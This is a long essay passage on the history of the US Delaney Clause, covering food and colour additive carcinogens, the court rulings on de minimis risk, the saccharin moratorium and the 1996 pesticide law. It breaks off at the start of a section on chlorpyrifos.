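D&C Green No. 5 colours shampoo, aftershave and some medicines. Chemists make it from another dye, Green No. 6, which they make from the chemical p-toluidine. A little p-toluidine remains in the finished Green No. 5. In a 1978 study, p-toluidine caused liver tumours in male mice.

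A few years earlier, finding traces of the carcinogen p-toluidine in Green No. 5 would probably have ended the dye's listing. Between 1976 and 1977 the FDA ended the listings of carbon black, graphite and five other colours because they contained, or might contain, traces of carcinogens. Even then it was not fully consistent, since it had always allowed dyes to contain limited amounts of lead and arsenic, both known carcinogens. For years there was no evidence of p-toluidine in Green No. 5, because the FDA's method could miss anything below 250 parts per million. The FDA asked the cosmetics trade association for a better method. The Japanese company Shiseido developed one that could detect 0.1 parts per million and found between 0.57 and 2.54 parts per million in three samples.

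In June 1982 the FDA listed the dye permanently anyway. Its order in the Federal Register (1982) treats the dye and the impurity separately. If the dye as a whole does not cause cancer in animals, the Delaney Clause does not apply to it, and the FDA judges the impurity under the general safety standard, which allows the agency to consider the dose. This approach became known as the constituent policy.

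In the dye's own test, male mice on the highest dose had more liver tumours than untreated mice, and the FDA's analysis, which allowed for early deaths, found the difference statistically significant. The FDA asked a board of outside scientists, who called the data "equivocal" and leaned towards considering the dye harmless. One of them suggested comparing the tumour rate with rates in untreated mice from earlier studies. The rate fell within the normal range, and the tumours had not progressed further than those in the untreated mice. The FDA concluded that the dye did not cause cancer; if it had found otherwise, the ban would have applied.

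To assess the risk from the impurity, the FDA estimated that a person would be exposed to no more than 10 milligrams of the dye a day, averaged over a lifetime, and that p-toluidine would make up no more than five parts per million of it. This gives a maximum of 50 nanograms of p-toluidine a day. Extrapolating from the mouse tumours, one method put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 30 million, and another at 1 in 300 million. The FDA admitted that it could not determine the true risk at low doses from such models. But it thought that a cautious model gives an upper limit, and that if this limit is tiny, nobody needs to know the true figure.

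Richard Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, traces this confidence to a series of decisions since the early 1970s that made the agency steadily more familiar with quantitative risk assessment. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, he finds an "interesting internal logic" in the development as a whole but considers its later steps debatable.

Glenn Scott, a member of the public who represented himself, objected. The FDA suspended the listing, considered his objections and reinstated it in November 1982. Scott then argued in court that the clause prohibits a dye containing any amount of a carcinogen, and that the FDA could not call the dye safe under the general standard either, because nobody can establish a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen. He did not dispute the FDA's tests.

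Scott lost on both points in the Sixth Circuit's *Scott v. FDA* (1984). The judges noted that Congress had told the FDA to consider impurities under the general standard but had not mentioned them in the Delaney Clause. They also quoted *Monsanto* on the FDA's discretion to disregard trifles, and agreed that the agency could apply the same reasoning to an impurity in a dye. In 1987 another appeals court refused to exempt two dyes that were themselves carcinogenic, and the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the two rulings did not conflict.

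The Sixth Circuit also gave considerable weight to the FDA's reading of the statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies this way, so courts might examine a new challenge more closely. The textual argument for the FDA's reading would remain, and it is fairly good.

The test of the whole dye is the weaker part of the policy. Green No. 5 made up 2 per cent of the diet of the mice on the highest dose. Even if the dye contained five parts per million of p-toluidine, their food contained only 0.1 parts per million. The mice that developed tumours in the 1978 study had eaten food with at least 500 parts per million, or at least 5,000 times as much. The test of the dye therefore could not have revealed a cancer risk from the impurity. The FDA accepted that impurities may be present "at levels too low to trigger a response" and argued that Congress had knowingly tolerated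 this.

If so, the real protection comes from the risk estimate under the general standard. For impurities, the FDA has in effect replaced a zero-risk standard with a health-only one. This is reasonable because all chemical products contain contaminants, and a ban on any detectable carcinogen would eventually remove nearly every dye as instruments improved. But Congress did not clearly choose this approach, and the same microgram of p-toluidine would be illegal if a manufacturer added it as a dye.

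### The solvent decisions of 2026

The distinction led to opposite results for a single chemical in November 2026. Methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, causes cancer in laboratory animals. The FDA had allowed it in the ink that marks fruit and vegetables, and had also let manufacturers use it, along with ethylene dichloride and trichloroethylene, to extract yellow, orange and red colours from annatto, paprika and turmeric.

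In *Carcinogenic Solvent Food and Color Additive Petitions*, Lefferts (2023) joined four environmental and health groups in asking the FDA to withdraw these permissions under the Delaney Clause. The FDA (2026) announced its response on 9 November. It withdrew permission for the ink because methylene chloride was a deliberate ingredient and so had to be deemed unsafe, but it refused the request about the three extraction solvents. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production* (2026), the FDA reasoned that any solvent left in the finished colour would be an impurity, which the clause does not cover.

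The FDA still withdrew the extraction permissions as abandoned, because the dye makers' trade association had shown in its own petition that manufacturers had stopped using the three solvents for these colours. Both changes take effect on 11 January 2027. Food Ingredients First expects no immediate changes to recipes (*US FDA revokes authorizations for solvent uses in natural food color manufacturing*, 2026). Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reports that consumer groups think such technicalities still leave a way for carcinogens to enter food.

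They have a point, because the FDA is encouraging food companies to switch from synthetic dyes to plant colours, and Mondaq lists residual solvents among the impurities that suppliers of those colours need to control. In March, US senator Booker (2026) urged the FDA to grant a related petition against benzene and the same three solvents in food production generally. The FDA removed the extraction solvents only because they were no longer used, so its legal position has not changed. If a manufacturer asked to use one of them again, the FDA would have to decide whether the residue was safe, but the Delaney Clause, as the FDA reads it, would not require it to refuse.

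## The attempt to exempt trivial risks, and why the courts refused

With impurities, packaging and animal drugs, the FDA had been able to say that the Delaney Clause did not apply to the substance in question. In 1986 it went further. It found that two dyes caused cancer in animals and accepted that the clause, read literally, would ban them, but approved them anyway because the risk to people was tiny. In 1988 the EPA, which by then set the limits on pesticide residues in food, did the same for pesticides. Both agencies relied on the de minimis doctrine, the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

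### The doctrine as it stood in 1979

The leading statement of the doctrine is *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The EPA had excused plants that emitted less than 50 tons of pollution a year from parts of a review that the Clean Air Act required before construction. The court disfavored exemptions that agencies create for whole categories, but it accepted two grounds for them. An agency may simplify its work if it cannot do everything the statute demands, and it may exempt cases so small that regulating them would achieve nothing.

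"Unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid", Judge Leventhal wrote, an agency probably has the power to exempt small cases when regulating them would "yield a gain of trivial or no value". The agency has to prove that the benefit of regulating is close to zero, and it can't use the exemption merely because a rule costs more than it achieves.

A cancer risk of one in several million looked like an obvious candidate for exemption. Leventhal had also written *Monsanto v. Kennedy*, which let the FDA ignore negligible traces from packaging, and the Sixth Circuit had applied that reasoning to an impurity in a dye. In 1985 the FDA relied on a calculated cancer risk to approve a use of the carcinogenic solvent methylene chloride. But nobody had tested whether Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid" when it wrote the Delaney Clause.

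### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied externally. In doing so, it abandoned its usual ways of avoiding the Delaney Clause. It called the animal tests state of the art, rejected the industry's argument that they were the wrong tests, and concluded that both dyes cause cancer in laboratory animals.

The cosmetics trade association and a panel of government scientists had each estimated the risk to people from the dyes in products such as lipstick, face powder, hair products and bath products. The panel put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed exempting any lifetime risk below 1 in 1 million. It admitted that in the past it would probably have refused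 both dyes "without any further discussion".

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges assumed the estimates were accurate and agreed that the risks were trivial. They borrowed comparisons from the trade association. A person runs a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould poison, every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, because cosmic radiation is stronger in Denver. Red No. 19 posed a ninth of that risk. To reach a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk, someone would need exposure to more than 40 million chemicals as dangerous as Orange No. 17.

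Judge Williams, who wrote the opinion, still found the wording "almost inescapable". For other hazards, the colour law tells the FDA to consider exposure, cumulative effects and other factors. For carcinogens, he wrote, Congress used the form "If A, then B". The FDA can use judgement in deciding whether an additive induces cancer, but if it decides that one does, it may not list it.

He then asked whether the reasons behind the de minimis doctrine could justify a less strict reading. The first, saving an agency's time, hardly applied because the FDA could call the risk trivial only after running the animal tests and then a risk assessment. He saw real force in the FDA's case on the second, avoiding absurd results. The clause covers only cancer. A manufacturer who loses a dye with a 1 in 20 million cancer risk might therefore switch to one that is poisonous in some other way and carries a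 risk of 1 in 10 million, leaving people less safe.

The legislative history was decisive. In 1960 some scientists had proposed to the House committee almost exactly what the FDA was now doing. They wanted to let the Secretary allow "a minute amount of a cancer-producing chemical" once a group of experts had concluded that it was probably harmless. The committee rejected this proposal, along with several milder ones, because it would "weaken the present anticancer clause". It also quoted Arthur Flemming's promise to return to Congress if scientists ever found a sound basis for setting safe amounts.

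The government and the trade association replied that Flemming had doubted that anyone could find a threshold dose, whereas the FDA was now estimating a small risk that it assumed to be real. Williams accepted the distinction but thought it weakened the FDA's position, because a Congress that would not let officials approve doses they believed harmless was unlikely to let them approve doses they believed slightly harmful.

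The best evidence for exempting trivial risks was an exchange in the Senate the day after it had passed the bill, when Senator Javits asked that officials apply the clause under a "rule of reason". The court found the phrase ambiguous, and the exchange came too late to show what Congress had meant when it voted.

Williams also gave possible reasons why a legislature might want such a rule. Cancer frightened people, and the committee thought colours were worth very little. Delaney said they had no value except "eye appeal", and Representative Sullivan said that women would rather give up some lipstick shades than wear unsafe ones. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had warned Congress that manufacturers might turn to dyes that were more dangerous in other ways.

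The trade association also argued that the same reasoning would ban many common foods, since researchers had by then reported that vitamins C and D, calcium and protein could cause cancer in animals. The court answered that it was deciding only about colours, and that food law, unlike colour law, exempts ingredients generally recognised as safe. It supposed that if a ban on essential foods ever became likely, the FDA would tell Congress and Congress would act.

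After Public Citizen sued, the FDA also published a fallback position. It argued that the words "induce cancer" expressed a regulatory judgement, so it could find that a dye which gave rats cancer did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court saw this as the same claim in another form. It left open only whether the clause covered dyes that caused cancer indirectly, as the FDA suspected Red No. 3 did with thyroid tumours. In its 2025 order, the FDA decided that the clause did cover such cases.

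The court reached its decision "with some reluctance". Congress had meant the agency to ask lawmakers for relief if the rule worked badly. Williams thought the time for that might have come, but wrote that the court could not "provide the desired escape".

The ruling left the FDA's policy on impurities in place, because in those cases the agency had found that the dye as a whole did not cause cancer. This distinction follows the wording of the statute and has little to do with the size of the risk. The FDA's higher estimate of the risk from the impurity in Green No. 5 was 1 in 30 million, about 600 times the risk from Orange No. 17, yet only Orange No. 17 had to come off the market.

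### Grapes and raisins

Pesticides raised the same problem on a much larger scale. For raw crops, the EPA set tolerances (maximum residues) under the 1954 pesticide law, which allowed balancing. The 1958 law let these residues "flow through" into processed food, so juice or flour could contain as much of a pesticide as the raw crop was allowed, even if the pesticide caused cancer. But if processing concentrated the residue above that level, it counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

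Suppose grapes contain 5 parts per million of a carcinogenic fungicide, the most the EPA allows. If four kilograms of grapes make one kilogram of raisins and no fungicide is lost in drying, the raisins contain 20 parts per million and are illegal. Yet someone who eats a kilogram of them takes in 20 milligrams of fungicide, the same amount as someone who eats four kilograms of the legal grapes.

The EPA's own practice widened the effect. Under its coordination policy, as an EPA notice describes it, the agency would generally refuse a tolerance for the raw crop if the processed food needed one and could not get it. It also would not register a pesticide for a food use until the maker had every tolerance the use required. So a finding about a pesticide in raisins could stop farmers from using it on any grapes.

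The National Research Council called this the Delaney paradox. Its appendix on the legislative history suggests that Congress created the paradox partly by accident. The FDA had already adopted the flow-through rule by regulation and wrote it into its own draft of the 1958 bill. When the committee added the Delaney Clause at the last minute, the FDA could hardly be expected to point out that its own provision left a gap in the clause.

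Turner (1998), a lawyer who defends the clause, denies in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* that there was a paradox. He argues that the law consistently set the same ceiling for raw and processed food. If the EPA thought a concentrated residue was harmless, it could raise the tolerance for the raw crop until the processed food came under it. This was not always necessary. In 1994 the EPA agreed that raisins needed no separate tolerance for the fungicide mancozeb, because processors wash them and the typical raisin ended up with less of it than the unprocessed grape.

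Turner is right that the numerical limits matched. But raising the raw limit whenever the processed food exceeded it would have left the clause prohibiting nothing, and would also have allowed more pesticide on fresh fruit.

### What each rule would remove

The EPA had asked the Council in 1985 to work out how the clause would affect pesticide regulation. The committee estimated the risks of 28 of the 53 pesticides that the EPA knew or suspected caused tumours. It multiplied the EPA's potency figure for each one by the amount people would eat if every food carried the maximum legal residue. Then it added up the risks and estimated how much of the total each of four possible rules would eliminate.

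| Rule | Share of estimated dietary cancer risk removed |
| --- | --- |
| Zero risk, all food | 100% |
| Zero risk, processed food and the crops it comes from | 55% |
| Limit of 1 in 1 million, raw and processed food together | 98% |
| Limit of 1 in 1 million, judged on processed food only | 35% |

The zero-risk rule for processed food, which is roughly the clause plus the coordination policy, reduces risk much less than a limit that tolerates some risk but covers all food, because much of the risk came from foods the clause did not cover. About 45 per cent came from foods that the EPA considered to have no processed form, including all meat, milk and poultry and many fruits and vegetables. Another 35 per cent came from the raw form of crops that were also processed, and only 20 per cent came from processed food itself.

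The limit of 1 in 1 million on all food would also have cost farmers less than a complete ban. It would have required revoking 32 per cent of the tolerances for the 28 pesticides, because 10 pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the risk.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Real residues often fall well below the legal maximum, nobody outside the EPA had formally reviewed its potency figures, and a different choice at one step of the calculation could change an estimate tenfold. The committee advised readers to rely on the overall pattern rather than the individual numbers. It also noted that the 98 per cent figure assumes the EPA gives no weight to a pesticide's benefits, and it expected the real reduction to be smaller. The study left out residues in drinking water and every health effect other than tumours.

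Its strongest evidence against the clause concerns substitution. The EPA had used the clause to keep new pesticides off the market but had never used it to revoke an old tolerance, and tolerances granted before 1978 accounted for about 90 per cent of the estimated risk. As a result, a weakly carcinogenic new fungicide could not replace a more carcinogenic old one. Nine tumour-causing fungicides made up about 90 per cent of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally swap one for another, so the committee calculated that removing them one at a time would often reduce the risk only slightly and could sometimes raise it. Judge Williams had only imagined a case in which the rule made people less safe, but the committee described a plausible one involving actual crops and chemicals. The EPA was partly to blame, because nothing in the clause told it to treat new pesticides more strictly than those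 already in use.

### The EPA's policy and *Les v. Reilly*

In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would allow concentrated residues of carcinogenic pesticides in processed food if they posed a negligible risk. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the EPA generally defined this as an added lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million or less. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported the change as the end of a 30-year ban. The announcement did formally end the ban, but the Council had already found 31 processed foods with tolerances that appeared to violate the clause.

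The EPA cited the Council's study to defend the policy, but it had not adopted the rule that scored 98 per cent. If a pesticide's risk exceeded 1 in 1 million and it needed no tolerance for processed food, the EPA could still approve it when the benefits outweighed the risks. The EPA could therefore keep balancing risks against benefits for the foods responsible for nearly half of the estimated risk. The Council had said that it would not endorse a negligible-risk standard unless the EPA applied it to all pesticides and all forms of food.

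Critics objected to the EPA as much as to the risk threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* complained that the policy gave broad discretion to a "highly politicized" agency, and cited decisions that let growers keep using the growth regulator Alar and the fungicide captan.

The *Public Citizen* ruling was an obstacle to exempting trivial risks, but the judges had expressly left the food additive version of the clause undecided. In May 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the EPA to revoke 14 pesticide tolerances, joined by the state of California, the group Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and several individuals. The EPA agreed to revoke some, but in 1991 it made a final decision to keep those for four pesticides. The petitioners went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,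 which ruled in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

The four were benomyl, used on raisins and tomato products; mancozeb, on raisins and on the bran and flour of several grains; phosmet, in cottonseed oil; and trifluralin, in peppermint and spearmint oils. The EPA had put all four on its 1988 list of carcinogens.

Judge Schroeder rejected the EPA's arguments fairly quickly. The agency argued that because the law allowed carcinogens on raw food, Congress could not have meant to ban traces in processed food. She replied that the flow-through provision set the exact boundary between the two rules. The EPA also argued that Congress had never meant to be so rigid about pesticides, but the case that had most alarmed Delaney involved Aramite, a pesticide. Finally, the EPA relied on the Council's evidence that the scheme made little sense. The court noted that Merrill, too, had called the clause unambiguous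 and unwise, and that bills to change it were already before Congress, and said, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

Her account of the clause's history is slightly oversimplified. She wrote that officials had read it as an absolute bar for thirty years. That is what they had said, but in practice the EPA had left the older tolerances alone.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. An EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency would begin revoking the four permits and didn't "have much option on that" (*Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*).

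### Purpose against discretion

Supporters of an exception argue that Congress wanted safe food and cosmetics, and that a ban that removes a risk of 1 in 19 billion does almost nothing for either. In their view, a flat rule made sense while nobody could estimate low-dose risks, but once agencies could, it should be read as applying only to risks large enough to matter. Cross (1997), in *The Consequences of Consensus*, goes much further and claims that overregulating pesticide residues harms public health.

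Opponents of the exception can accept all of that and still question who decides. Under a de minimis exception, the decision depends on the estimated size of the risk rather than on whether rats developed cancer, and that estimate depends on choices about models, exposure and potency that the D.C. Circuit itself described as partly matters of policy. In the dyes case, one of the two risk assessments came from the trade association that wanted to sell the dyes. Turner defends the clause as a division of labour in which scientists determine whether a substance causes cancer and elected representatives decide how much cancer risk to accept.

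The case for exempting trivial risks depends largely on whether Congress wrote the clause because it lacked knowledge or because it distrusted officials. If lack of knowledge was the only reason, better science would weaken the reason for the rule. Flemming's promise suggests that both reasons played a part, but it favours the courts, because it left Congress, not his department, to decide when the science was good enough. An agency that acts on its own judgment of the science is making a decision Congress had kept for itself.

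The courts were right on the text, though this is clearer for colours than for pesticides, since few members of Congress can have been thinking about pesticide residues in raisins in 1958. Even so, the statute explicitly applies the additive rules to concentrated residues, and the EPA had no good answer to that.

It is harder to say whether the rulings protected anyone. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had been exposed to Red No. 19 at the panel's worst-case level, about 27 would have been expected to develop cancer from it over their lifetimes. The same calculation for Orange No. 17 gives about 0.01 cancers. The ban on the red dye eliminated some cosmetic shades and may have prevented a few cancers, unless manufacturers replaced the dye with something worse. The ban on the orange dye had no measurable benefit.

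The Council's estimates for pesticides are more favourable to the Ninth Circuit's ruling than the EPA's argument implied. Strict enforcement, with the coordination policy, would have removed 55 per cent of the estimated risk. The 1988 policy set a firm limit only for the same group of crops, and that limit was looser, so it could not have guaranteed a larger reduction. The gains that favoured the Council's preferred rule came largely from foods the clause had never covered. As Turner points out, the EPA could already apply a limit of 1 in 1 million to those foods without an exception to the Delaney Clause.

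However, strict enforcement barely happened. In California, a state official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers used benomyl on about 40 crops that are processed and trifluralin on about 36, but a spokesman for the state's Farm Bureau thought farmers could probably find alternatives to all four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly*. In July 1993 the EPA ordered the processed-food tolerances revoked, and manufacturers obtained stays in several cases. According to the GAO, the agency had at first left the matching raw-food tolerances in place, despite its own coordination policy. Turner counts only three pesticides with final revocations by 1996, when Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause: mancozeb on wheat bran, propylene oxide on glacé fruit, prunes and starch, and simazine in drinking water and molasses. Of these, only mancozeb was among the four in *Les v. Reilly*.

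## How Congress suspended the ban for saccharin and replaced it for pesticides

The judges who refused to exempt trivial risks told the agencies to take the problem to Congress. Congress had already relaxed the Delaney Clause for animal drugs in 1962 and stopped the FDA from applying it to saccharin in 1977. In 1996 it removed pesticide residues from the clause and wrote a different test for them.

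### The rats and the 800 drinks

Chemists discovered saccharin in 1879, and Americans had eaten it since about 1900. The FDA listed it as generally recognised as safe until 1972, when early results from a long feeding study suggested that it gave rats bladder tumours. The agency took it off the list but let food companies keep using it, within limits, under a temporary additive regulation. This made saccharin legally an additive, so a cancer finding would trigger the clause.

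*Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), a study by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, reports an FDA experiment in which 7 of 23 male rats that ate saccharin as 7.5 per cent of their diet had bladder tumours, compared with 1 of 25 untreated males. Lower doses made no difference. In a Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation experiment, 7 of 15 males on a 5 per cent diet had malignant bladder tumours, compared with none of 12 untreated males. The National Academy of Sciences still declined to blame saccharin in 1974, partly because the commercial product contained an impurity called OTS.

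Canadian researchers ran a third experiment to answer that objection. They fed some rats a diet containing 5 per cent saccharin without OTS and fed others OTS alone, and they exposed a second generation from conception. The saccharin rats developed more bladder tumours than the untreated rats, and the OTS rats did not.

The dose was equivalent to a person drinking 800 diet drinks a day, and opponents of a ban emphasized that figure. The Office of Technology Assessment defended the method, noting that many chemicals fed to animals at 5 per cent of the diet do not cause cancer. Its review also contains better grounds for criticizing the study. The Canadians tested only one dose of saccharin, so their results could not show how risk changed with dose. Their saccharin-fed rats also gained less weight than official testing guidelines allowed, which is a sign of poisoning.

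The Office concluded that saccharin was a carcinogen in rats, though one of the weakest ever detected. Aflatoxin was more than a million times as potent. But so many people ate saccharin that even a weak carcinogen could do substantial harm. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney*, an article in the radical scientists' magazine Science for the People, scaled down the rat results in proportion to dose and estimated 1,200 human cancers a year. The Office considered all estimates of this kind unreliable, and the human studies then available were too insensitive to settle the matter.

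### Eight months from ban to moratorium

On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that the law required it to remove saccharin from food. Its formal proposal in April would have let companies sell saccharin only on its own, as an over-the-counter drug, and only if they proved that it improved health, which nobody had ever tested.

Saccharin had been the only artificial sweetener on the American market since the cyclamate ban. American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025) describes the outrage of dieters, diabetics and the companies that supplied them at the saccharin ban. Time reported that in one week, two of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices were about it. Representative Barbara Mikulski, a dieter herself, compared the ban to Prohibition and imagined "speakeasies selling diet soda". Cummings (1984), in *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners*, attributes Congress's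 suspension of the ban to pressure from industry as well as the public.

In June a separate Canadian study of people linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer in men, and the FDA said this reinforced its case against saccharin. The Senate nevertheless voted 87 to 7 in September to block the ban, and the House voted 375 to 23 in October. President Carter signed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act on 23 November.

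The Act barred the FDA from restricting saccharin for 18 months based on the existing evidence. It required a label warning that saccharin had been "determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals", and it ordered studies of saccharin's risks and benefits and of whether food law should weigh one against the other. It did not change the Delaney Clause. A Senate aide told Time that members dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food". A moratorium let them avoid that vote because it neither declared saccharin safe nor set an acceptable level of risk.

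The first moratorium expired in May 1979, and Congress did not renew it until June 1980. Saccharin stayed on sale in the meantime, although the Act no longer protected it. Further renewals followed, and according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *The sweet life*, Congress blocked the FDA eight times in all. Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984) reports that regulators had come to see saccharin as a test case for food-safety law as a whole. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991.

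### Did science correct the rule?

By the late 1990s researchers had a good explanation for the rat tumours. Large doses of sodium saccharin change a rat's urine so that tiny crystals containing calcium phosphate form in it. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, the surviving cells multiply to repair the damage, and the constant growth can lead to tumours. Human urine has a different composition and does not produce the crystals. The Office of Technology Assessment had rejected a related idea in 1977, that bladder stones caused the tumours, because the tumours were not associated with stones in at least two of the three experiments.

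In May 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected human carcinogens. That December Congress repealed the warning label requirement in a large spending bill. Reason's *Saccharin Saga* reports that the EPA later removed saccharin from its lists of hazardous substances.

Congress suspended the saccharin ban because the product was popular, not because new science had shown the ban to be mistaken. It acted within nine months of the FDA's announcement, when three experiments and one study of people suggested harm, and more than twenty years before the National Toxicology Program changed its view. The decision later turned out to be right.

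Other additives with similar evidence against them were not spared. Cyclamate is still banned in the United States, and the FDA has withdrawn its approval of Red No. 3, although the evidence that either causes cancer in people is weak. Cyclamate was also widely used, but its users could switch to saccharin in 1969. Saccharin users had no substitute in 1977, which seems to have mattered more than the toxicology.

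The moratorium had some merit. Congress kept the warning to consumers, funded research, and had to vote again to extend the moratorium each time it expired, so it could have let the ban go ahead if evidence of harm in humans had grown stronger. But the legal problem remained, because the FDA still reads the Delaney clause as applying regardless of how a chemical causes tumours, and on that reading it's hard to see why saccharin would be exempt.

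### The pesticide bargain

The 1992 ruling in *Les v. Reilly* required the EPA to enforce the clause against pesticides in processed food. The agency settled later litigation by agreeing to a timetable for deciding which residue limits to revoke. In its report on the bill, *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (1996), the House Committee on Commerce warned that revocations could affect an estimated 100 crops, and that many of the revocations would involve pesticides whose risk the EPA itself considered negligible. Farmers and food companies therefore needed a new law quickly.

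Environmental groups had their own reason to negotiate. In 1993 the National Research Council published a report on pesticides in the diets of infants and children. Two government economists summed up its findings in the Agriculture Department's magazine FoodReview as "Children are not little adults". Children eat more of certain foods for their size, and some poisons affect them differently while they are developing. The Council wanted regulators to go beyond what existing law required by counting exposure from every source and applying an extra safety factor of up to ten when there was evidence of harm to the young or the data were incomplete.

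The first version of the bill, which had about 240 co-sponsors in the House, gave industry most of what it wanted. It would have repealed the clause for pesticides and made the EPA weigh health against economic benefits for every residue limit, according to *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* by the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group.

Aidala (2026), in *Happy 30-Year Anniversary FQPA!*, a retrospective published by a law firm, explains how that bill turned into a compromise. The Republicans who had won the House in 1994 faced reports that lobbyists were writing their environmental policy. By the summer of 1996 the Speaker's office reportedly wanted a "green vote" to counter them. Staff for the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee already knew the subject and many of the interest groups from earlier talks on food safety. The committee approved the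 new text 45 to 0 on 17 July. The House passed it 417 to 0 on 23 July, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote the next day, and President Clinton signed it on 3 August.

Congress could agree unanimously because each side got something it could not have won alone. Industry got rid of the clause and, with some exceptions, separate state limits. Environmental groups got a rule for children that covered all food, not just the small part the clause had covered.

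### From "reasonable certainty" to a number

Under the Act, the EPA may set a tolerance, or leave an old one in place, only if it finds "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". Aggregate exposure includes residues of the pesticide in all foods, in drinking water and from uses around the home, but not exposure at work. The agency must also consider other pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

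The method depends on whether the harm has a threshold dose. If it does, the EPA takes the highest dose that had no effect in animals and, as the committee expected, divides it by 100. The Act then requires another factor of ten for infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. If the highest no-effect dose in rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, dividing by 100 gives a limit of 0.1, and the extra factor of ten lowers it to 0.01.

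For a carcinogen without a known threshold, the EPA multiplies exposure by a potency figure, called Q star, to get a lifetime cancer risk. The committee understood that the agency treated a risk of one in a million as negligible and expected it to continue. If Q star is 0.01 for each milligram per kilogram per day, a risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 7 micrograms a day for a 70-kilogram adult. Exposure from all uses of the pesticide has to fit within that amount. If residues on apples, grapes and lawns already add up to 7 micrograms, the maker can't add tomatoes without reducing exposure from another use.

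The number appears in the committee's report, while the Act contains only the words "reasonable certainty". Members of Congress who had dreaded voting on an acceptable amount of cancer in 1977 therefore did not have to do so in 1996 either. But the committee said that any new interpretation of those words should be at least as protective, and that the EPA should have to prove that it was.

The automatic tenfold margin applies only to effects with a threshold, so it doesn't cover carcinogens judged by the one-in-a-million method, though the EPA must still find those safe for children. The Act also gives companies a reason to study how their products cause cancer, because proof that a pesticide has a threshold could raise its limit. Under the Delaney Clause, the same proof would have made no difference. James Wilson, a risk analyst writing in the policy magazine Resources in October 1996, estimated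 that the new limit might be up to forty times higher.

### An exception few expected anyone to use

The Act still allows some balancing, but only for existing tolerances and only for harm without a threshold. The EPA may keep a tolerance that fails the normal test if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk than the residue poses, or if losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt the domestic food supply.

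Even then, the risk in any year may not exceed ten times the yearly risk the normal test would allow, and the risk over a lifetime may not exceed twice the normal limit. The lifetime cap restricts how long the higher yearly risk can last. If the normal limit is one in a million spread evenly over 70 years, just under eight years at ten times the normal yearly rate, with the normal rate for the rest of a person's life, would bring the lifetime risk to two in a million. The exception can therefore allow time to find a substitute, but not indefinite heavy use.

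The tolerance must also be safe for children, and the EPA has to review it after five years. The Act required grocers to display a list of the pesticides kept under the exception and the crops concerned. FoodReview reported that many people expected little use of the exception because growers would fear the publicity. Wilson also expected little use, but for an economic reason: a company could gain much more by proving a threshold than from the exception's factor of two. The exception's conditions in the U.S. Code have not changed since Congress enacted them.

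### Ten years of reassessment

Congress gave the EPA ten years to check every existing tolerance against the new test, starting with those that seemed most dangerous. By 2006 the agency had finished about 99 per cent of them.

| Result | Tolerances | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke | 3,200 | 33% |
| Modify | 1,200 | 12% |
| Keep as safe | 5,237 | 54% |

The first row overstates the effect on farming. FoodReview notes that manufacturers declined to support 232 of 614 groups of older pesticides in an earlier safety review, so some of the revoked tolerances must have been for products nobody was selling. But the EPA had almost never revoked a tolerance under the Delaney Clause, so even a fraction of the 3,200 is a large change.

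In 1999 the EPA imposed new restrictions on two organophosphates, a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system. Citing the risk to children, it ended most uses of methyl parathion and restricted azinphos-methyl. Farmers complained that the agency was in effect enforcing zero risk, while environmental groups complained that it waived the tenfold margin too readily.

The margins unintentionally led some manufacturers to begin testing pesticides on human volunteers, because human data could remove the safety factor that allows for differences between animals and people. The EPA stopped considering such studies in 1998. The National Academies later advised that they could be ethical under strict conditions, and Congress intervened. The agency then adopted rules that permit some of these studies but bar research that exposes pregnant women or children.

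### Chlorpyrifos

The longest dispute under the Act concerns chlorpyrifos, another organophosphate. In 2000 its makers agreed with the EPA to end nearly all household uses, but most farm uses continued. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned the agency to revoke every food tolerance for it, and they later cited studies that linked exposure before birth to slower mental development.

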